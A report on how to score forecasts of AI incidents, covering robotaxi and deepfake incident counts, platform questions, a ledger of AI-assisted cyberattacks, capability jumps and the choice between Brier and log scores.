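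Scoring the forecast requires the monthly counts for the forecast period, which were still changing after the paper came out. At least four robotaxi incidents from the period entered the database only between May and July 2026. They include a Hellobike robotaxi that struck two pedestrians in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou in December 2025, and a Waymo car that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix in January 2026. The forecast implies 9.6 incidents over the year, so leaving out four would make a large difference.

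The score also depends on which incidents count as part of the category. The original series includes the 2017 Waze incident. In January 2026 a navigation system sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge in Spokane, Washington, injuring seven people, and in February GPS directed an Amazon van onto tidal flats in Essex. Atherton lists both as new incidents. Anyone rescoring the forecast has to decide whether they belong in the same category as the Waze incident.

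The paper also contains a rival forecast of about 14 incidents for the same twelve months, which comes from extending its regression with a rising rate. This forecast gets the better log score if the final total is 12 or more, and the flat forecast does otherwise. A single year cannot settle which model is right, but the comparison requires only a frozen version of the data.

### Deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues published forecasts of deepfake incidents for the twelve months after September 2025. They used three models: ARIMA, a standard time-series model; Prophet, which extends recent trends; and a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that drifts back towards the long-run average. The fourth column of the table shows how often a count would fall inside the interval if the forecast average were exactly right and the counts followed a Poisson distribution. The last two columns give the interval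 score for a month with 9 incidents and for one with 13, about the average from February to September 2025.

| Model | Forecast a month | 95% interval | Coverage if the average is right | Score if 9 occur | Score if 13 occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | 83% | 7 | 47 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | 78% | 129 | 9 |
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | 98% | 126 | 286 |

The ARIMA and Prophet intervals are too narrow even if deepfake counts follow a Poisson distribution, the assumption most favourable to them. The counts vary more than that, so the intervals' real coverage is probably even lower.

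The paper tests none of the three models on months left out of the fitting, so readers have no evidence about which forecast to trust. It reports a 46.7% divergence between the models, defined as the highest forecast minus the lowest, divided by the highest, but that formula gives 84%. The reported figure is close to the gap between Prophet and ARIMA, without the Gaussian process.

Abraham and colleagues offer the average of the three forecasts, 9.3 a month, as a central planning estimate, but they recommend planning for several scenarios. The average is a single number, so scoring it with the log score requires assuming a distribution. One option is a Poisson distribution with mean 9.3. Another is an equal-weight mixture of three Poisson distributions, each with one model's forecast as its mean.

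| Incidents in the month | Log score, Poisson with mean 9.3 | Log score, equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

The mixture scores slightly worse in months with a moderate number of incidents and much better in very quiet or very busy months. It also shows the disagreement between the models, which is lost in the single average.

The forecast period ended in September 2026, so a scorer could soon compare all three models on the RPS, the log score and the interval score. But the incident record depends partly on how hard editors search. While preparing his roundup for May to July 2026, Atherton searched Kosovo's local media for earlier incidents that the international press had missed. That search added eight cases of purportedly AI-generated political images or videos dated to May 2026, nearly as many as ARIMA forecast for all deepfakes in a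 month. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. A model that forecast 16 a month could therefore score better than one that forecast 9 because an editor searched more thoroughly.

McGregor (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, presented this work at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. In his slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, he concludes that even nowcasting is possible "But also super hard". He also proposes a simpler question, whether a technology's harms and its use are each increasing or decreasing. Forecasters could give a probability for each direction, and if the organiser defined "increasing" in advance, the forecasts could be graded with the Brier score.

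### Questions on forecasting platforms

Unlike the research teams, forecasting platforms ask many people for probabilities and set in advance the rule for deciding the outcome. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many the OECD monitor would record in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology from February to May 2026. The monitor recorded 59 in the same months of 2024 and 103 in 2025. Forecasters divided their probability among five ranges.

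The table shows the crowd's opening-day forecast and how it would score for each possible outcome. For comparison, it includes a forecaster who gives every range 20%. The RPS here sums squared gaps over the ranges instead of over single counts.

| Range containing the outcome | Crowd's probability | Crowd's RPS | RPS of equal probabilities | Crowd's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | 1.91 | 1.20 | infinite |
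| 75 to 104 | 7% | 0.91 | 0.60 | 2.66 |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.69 |
| 165 or more | 2% | 1.60 | 1.20 | 3.91 |

A forecast that gives every range the same probability gets a log score of 1.61 whatever happens, and on either score the crowd beats it only if the outcome is between 105 and 134. The crowd's forecast is confident, since even someone who knew that the count would follow a Poisson distribution with mean 120 would give that range only 83%. The count had risen by 75% the year before, and another rise like that would bring it to 180, in a range the crowd gave 2%. However, few people forecast on opening day, and a fair evaluation would average the crowd's scores over every day the question was open.

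Good Judgment Open avoided most of the problems with sparse counts by using a four-month total, which was very unlikely to be zero. The question also specifies the source, the industry filter and the months. However, the platform takes the total once the monitor shows data for May, so May has had less time for late additions than February, and the question does not specify a frozen version of the data.

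Other questions ask only whether something will happen. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters collectively gave it about a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

The crowd's Brier score on that question is 0.0001 and its log score is 0.01, both nearly perfect. A forecast of 0% would have scored slightly better, and one of 5% would have had a log score of 0.05. These differences are too small to show who judged the risk well. By the rule of three, about 300 similar, independent questions would all have to resolve No to rule out a true chance above 1% with 95% confidence.

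## How should misuse cases and capability jumps be scored?

AI-caused disasters are too rare to count, but smaller cyberattacks that use AI now happen often. *AI Hacking Incidents*, an online ledger, lists attacks since 2023 in which, according to published reports, the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. It had 289 entries on 17 November 2026. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The last column of the table combines the 67 and the 25.

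| Year | Entries | Entries a month | Chance of an empty month (Poisson) | Entries in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0.42 | 66% | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 2.25 | 11% | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 6.7 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 16.8 | practically zero | 79 |

Eight months of 2023 have no entries, the number implied by a Poisson distribution with that year's mean. Only two months of 2024 are empty. A forecaster who knew the rate would have expected to beat the all-zero forecast by 29% on the ranked probability score (RPS) in 2023 and by 86% in 2026, so sparse data is no longer a problem for the total.

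The run of zeros ended later, and more suddenly, for attacks in which AI did part of the work. By the end of 2024 the ledger had recorded none for 24 months in a row, and the rule of three would have excluded rates above 1.5 a year. The ledger then recorded 13 in 2025. At a constant rate of 1.5 a year, the chance of 13 or more is about one in 130 million. The rule of three assumes a constant rate, and that assumption failed.

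Some of the growth may come from how the ledger was compiled. It counts published reports, and its author built it in the weeks before November 2026, so it may have missed older attacks that got little coverage. Its totals also change between snapshots. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, gave 286 entries, 174 of them for 2026, while the site showed 289 and 177.

An organiser also has to choose which grades of evidence to count. "Confirmed" (146 entries) means the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, with evidence such as recovered prompts. "Strong" (110) means a credible security firm or agency inferred it from traces such as code style. "Suspected" (33) covers thin or second-hand evidence. Counting only confirmed cases makes the early record much sparser, with one entry in 2023 and 14 in 2024.

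### Bursts

Nine of those 14 confirmed entries fall in two months, five in February 2024 and four in October. The February entries are five state-linked hacking groups that had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed all five together. Three of the October entries come from a single OpenAI report.

The Poisson distribution assumes that events arrive independently, and entries that share a publication don't. Suppose instead that publications arrive independently and that each one adds k entries. The variance of the monthly count, divided by its mean, is then

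Σk² / Σk

with both sums running over the publications. If the other six confirmed entries of 2024 came from one publication each, the ratio is (25 + 9 + 6)/14, or 2.9. The actual ratio is 2.3, and a Poisson distribution would give 1.

A Poisson forecast with the year's mean of 1.17 entries per month gives a 0.7% chance of five or more entries in a month, or about one such month in 12 years. Its log score for February 2024 is 5.2, compared with 3.9 for a negative binomial with the same mean and r = 1. Over the whole year, the totals are 19.8 and 17.9, so the twelve counts were about six times as likely under the negative binomial. This is modest evidence for the negative binomial, since I picked r after seeing the data.

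A score can also target clustering directly. Heinrich-Mertsching and colleagues simulate many event patterns from each forecast, calculate one summary of each pattern, and use the CRPS to score the simulated summaries against the summary of the real pattern. The resulting score is proper for any choice of summary. For incidents, the summary could be the number of pairs of entries that fall in the same month. The confirmed entries of 2024 contain 16 such pairs, while the Poisson forecast implies about 8 on average and the negative binomial about 16. The score cannot replace the RPS or the log score, because very different processes can produce the same summary.

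### A change of regime

Part of the apparent clustering in the ledger comes from a rising rate of incidents. Across all grades, the variance of the monthly counts is 2.2 times their mean for 2023 and 2024 together, but 1.1 times for 2023 alone and 1.7 times for 2024 alone.

Suppose two forecasters predicted the 2025 total at the end of 2024, knowing that 2024 had 27 entries. One forecast a Poisson distribution with mean 27. The other put 80% weight on that distribution and 20% on a Poisson with mean 81, in case the rate tripled. The 2025 total was 80.

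| | Log score if 27 occur | Log score if 80 occur |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson with mean 27 | 2.6 | 37.0 |
| 20% chance that the rate triples | 2.8 | 4.7 |

The hedge worsens the score by 0.2 in a year when nothing changes and improves it by 32 in a year when the rate triples. It also improves the RPS, though less sharply, from 50 to about 33 for the actual outcome. Neither score needs adjusting for the change of regime, because a proper score already rewards forecasters who give such a change its due probability.

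Excluding 2025 from the scoring as an exceptional year would be a mistake, because it would spare the forecasters who ruled out the change. Restarting the contest from the month when the rate rose would have the same effect, and the organiser could identify that month only in hindsight.

A scale or long-run baseline taken from the quiet years would be as outdated here as for deepfakes, so the last 12 months are a better baseline. Organisers should also publish each year's scores separately, because even a forecaster who knew the rate would expect a monthly RPS of about 0.3 in 2023 and 2.3 in 2026. They could also ask for the probability that next year's total will be more than double this year's, which would show directly who expected a change.

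### What counts as a capability jump?

Capability jumps are harder to count than attacks because a jump is defined relative to a trend, which someone has to estimate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the previous rate, so it counts as a 95-year jump.

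AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. The number of jumps depends on the definition:

| Definition | Count |
|---|---|
| At least 10 years of progress at once | 88 |
| At least 100 years | 39 |
| At least 10 years, and a clear break with the earlier trend | 20 |
| At least 100 years, and a clear break | 14 |
| Separate events behind those 14 | 10 |

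On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were jumps of at least 100 years with a clear break. The researchers treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound because they decided subjectively what counted as a clear break and chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends as much on the assumed shape of the trend as on the threshold. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped 10 to 100 years ahead of trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876 if the trend is linear or exponential, but never if it is a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. The choice of measure also matters. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest one still standing.

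The two AI cases in the study show no jump. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning famous, was not ten years ahead of the previous two years' trend in image recognition. The best chess program's rating also never jumped ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018.

A threshold of ten years is too long for a measure that grows quickly. If a capability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A threshold for AI therefore has to be in months, and the number of jumps counted then depends on the estimated doubling time. Suppose a new model quadruples the previous record four months after it was set. With a doubling time of four months, that is eight months of progress, so the model is four months early. With a doubling time of seven months, it is ten months early. A six-month threshold would count the model as a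 jump only if the doubling time is estimated at seven months.

To score forecasts of capability jumps, an organiser should publish the trend line, the measure and the threshold before the contest opens. If the trend doubles every four months, "six months ahead of the line" means a result at least 2.8 times as high as the line on the chosen date. A better option is to ask for a probability distribution of the result itself and score it with the CRPS, because anyone can then calculate the forecast probability of a jump under their own definition.

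### Scoring "not yet"

Many forecasts concern the first time something happens, such as the first cyberattack run by an AI, and their resolution also depends on a definition. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) covers an espionage campaign in which AI automated 80–90% of the tactical hacking tasks. Whether this campaign counts depends on whether the definition allows humans to do the remaining 10–20%.

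The simplest waiting-time forecast gives the same probability p to each quarter, provided that the event hasn't happened yet. The chance that it first happens in quarter k is then

P(T = k) = (1 − p)^(k−1) · p

and the chance that it has not happened after n quarters is (1 − p)^n. The log score for "not yet" is therefore −n · ln(1 − p). If the event happens in quarter k, the score is −(k − 1) · ln(1 − p) − ln p. These totals equal the sums of the scores for the separate quarters, so an organiser can score each quarter as it ends and doesn't have to wait for the event.

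The table compares forecasts of 10% and 2% a quarter, and the Brier scores are also sums over quarters.

| Outcome | Score | 10% a quarter | 2% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quarters without the event | Log | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| | Brier | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Event in the eighth quarter | Log | 3.04 | 4.05 |
| | Brier | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The lower forecast leads on both scores after eight empty quarters, but the higher one leads if the event comes in the eighth quarter. Neither result is strong evidence, because eight empty quarters have a 43% chance even if the true rate is 10% a quarter, and one event is far too few to tell two forecasters apart.

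An organiser could instead score the forecast date with the RPS, which compares the forecast chance that the event has happened by each quarter with whether it has. The result depends heavily on how long the contest runs. If the event comes in the eighth quarter and the contest ends then, the 2% forecaster has the better score, 0.77 against 1.08, because they gave the event a lower chance of happening in the first seven quarters. If the contest runs for ten years, the 10% forecaster has the better score, 1.9 against 13.5.

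The timing of rewards can also distort forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) point out in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that a platform usually scores a question as soon as the event happens, but only at the deadline if it doesn't. Forecasters who prefer early rewards therefore care more about scoring well if the event happens. Someone who believes the chance is 20% and values an immediate reward 25% more than one at the deadline gets the best expected discounted Brier score by reporting about 24%.

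Researchers compared 775 Metaculus questions about events with a fixed date, such as election results, to 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. The gap remained after the researchers balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters only with themselves.

Impatience may not fully explain the gap. Half of the forecasts looked less than about four months ahead, and by the paper's formula, forecasters would have to value immediate rewards at least a quarter more than later ones to produce a gap that large. People may also expect too much to happen. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, but a tendency to expect dramatic events would produce that pattern too.

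They consider four remedies and prefer paying rewards on fixed dates. The other three are abolishing rewards, correcting the forecasts afterwards, and raising later rewards, which requires knowing how impatient forecasters are. Quarterly scoring is a version of the fixed-date remedy. If the organiser pays out only at the end of each quarter, forecasters are paid at the same time whether or not the event has happened, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

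Scoring only the questions that have already resolved creates another bias. Of 100 questions with a five-year deadline, each about an event with a 10% chance per year, about ten will have resolved after one year, all of them Yes. The correct five-year forecast of 41% will then look far too low. Hoga and Lehmann avoided this by including only questions whose deadlines had passed.

### Brier score or log score?

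The Brier score compares probabilities by their difference and the log score mainly by their ratio. If an event first happens in the eighth quarter, a forecaster who gave 0% every quarter has a total Brier score of 1, barely worse than the 0.96 for one who gave 2%. The total log score is infinite for the 0% forecaster and 4.05 for the 2% forecaster.

The Brier score also gives little credit for skill on rare events when a contest mixes them with common ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% chance and 50 that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, wins with a lower average of about 0.10. If that improvement comes from calibrated forecasts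 of about 18% and 82%, the two forecasters' log scores are 0.347 and 0.338, so the second still wins, but by 3% instead of about 20%.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* recommends choosing a scoring rule based on how the forecast will be used. It suggests the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence that nothing will happen could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. A warning system for AI-run cyberattacks resembles the first case. The entry rules would still need to set a minimum probability.

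The same paper warns against scores that reward forecasters for beating one another. In the gambling score that seismologists have used, a forecaster's reward depends on how their probability compares with the average of all the entries. If the true chance is 0.1% and the organiser ranks forecasters by their reward against a reference forecast of 0.4%, a forecast of exactly zero has the best expected reward. The same happens with three or more competitors if the others' probabilities are too high, so such a score would push forecasts of rare misuse towards zero.

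### How well do people judge small probabilities?

People seem to overestimate small chances, but the size of the error is uncertain. On the lines that Hoga and Lehmann fitted to the Metaculus data, events given a 10% chance happened a little over 5% of the time for both kinds of question. Below about 5%, the lines give negative frequencies, so they can't show whether people distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

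Betting markets provide much more data. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket, where a contract pays one dollar if an event happens. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, which suggests that unlikely events were overpriced, though the 95% confidence interval includes zero. With every contract weighted equally, the average loss was 6.3 cents. With related contracts grouped together, such as those on the candidates in one election, and each group weighted equally, buyers gained 4.1 cents.

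A loss of 6.3 cents per dollar means that a contract priced at 5 cents paid out roughly 4.7% of the time, which is a small error for most purposes. Unlikely outcomes were also overpriced in politics but underpriced in sports, so these results are weak evidence about how people would judge AI incidents.

Forecasters can also make useful distinctions between small probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters in a study he co-wrote gained most from precise numbers when the probabilities were very small. The log score penalizes rounding more at small probabilities. Rounding a correct 2% up to 5% adds 0.012 to the expected penalty, while rounding 42% up to 45% adds 0.002. Under the Brier score, both add 0.0009. An entry form that accepts only multiples of 5% would therefore discard the most valuable information in forecasts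 of rare events.
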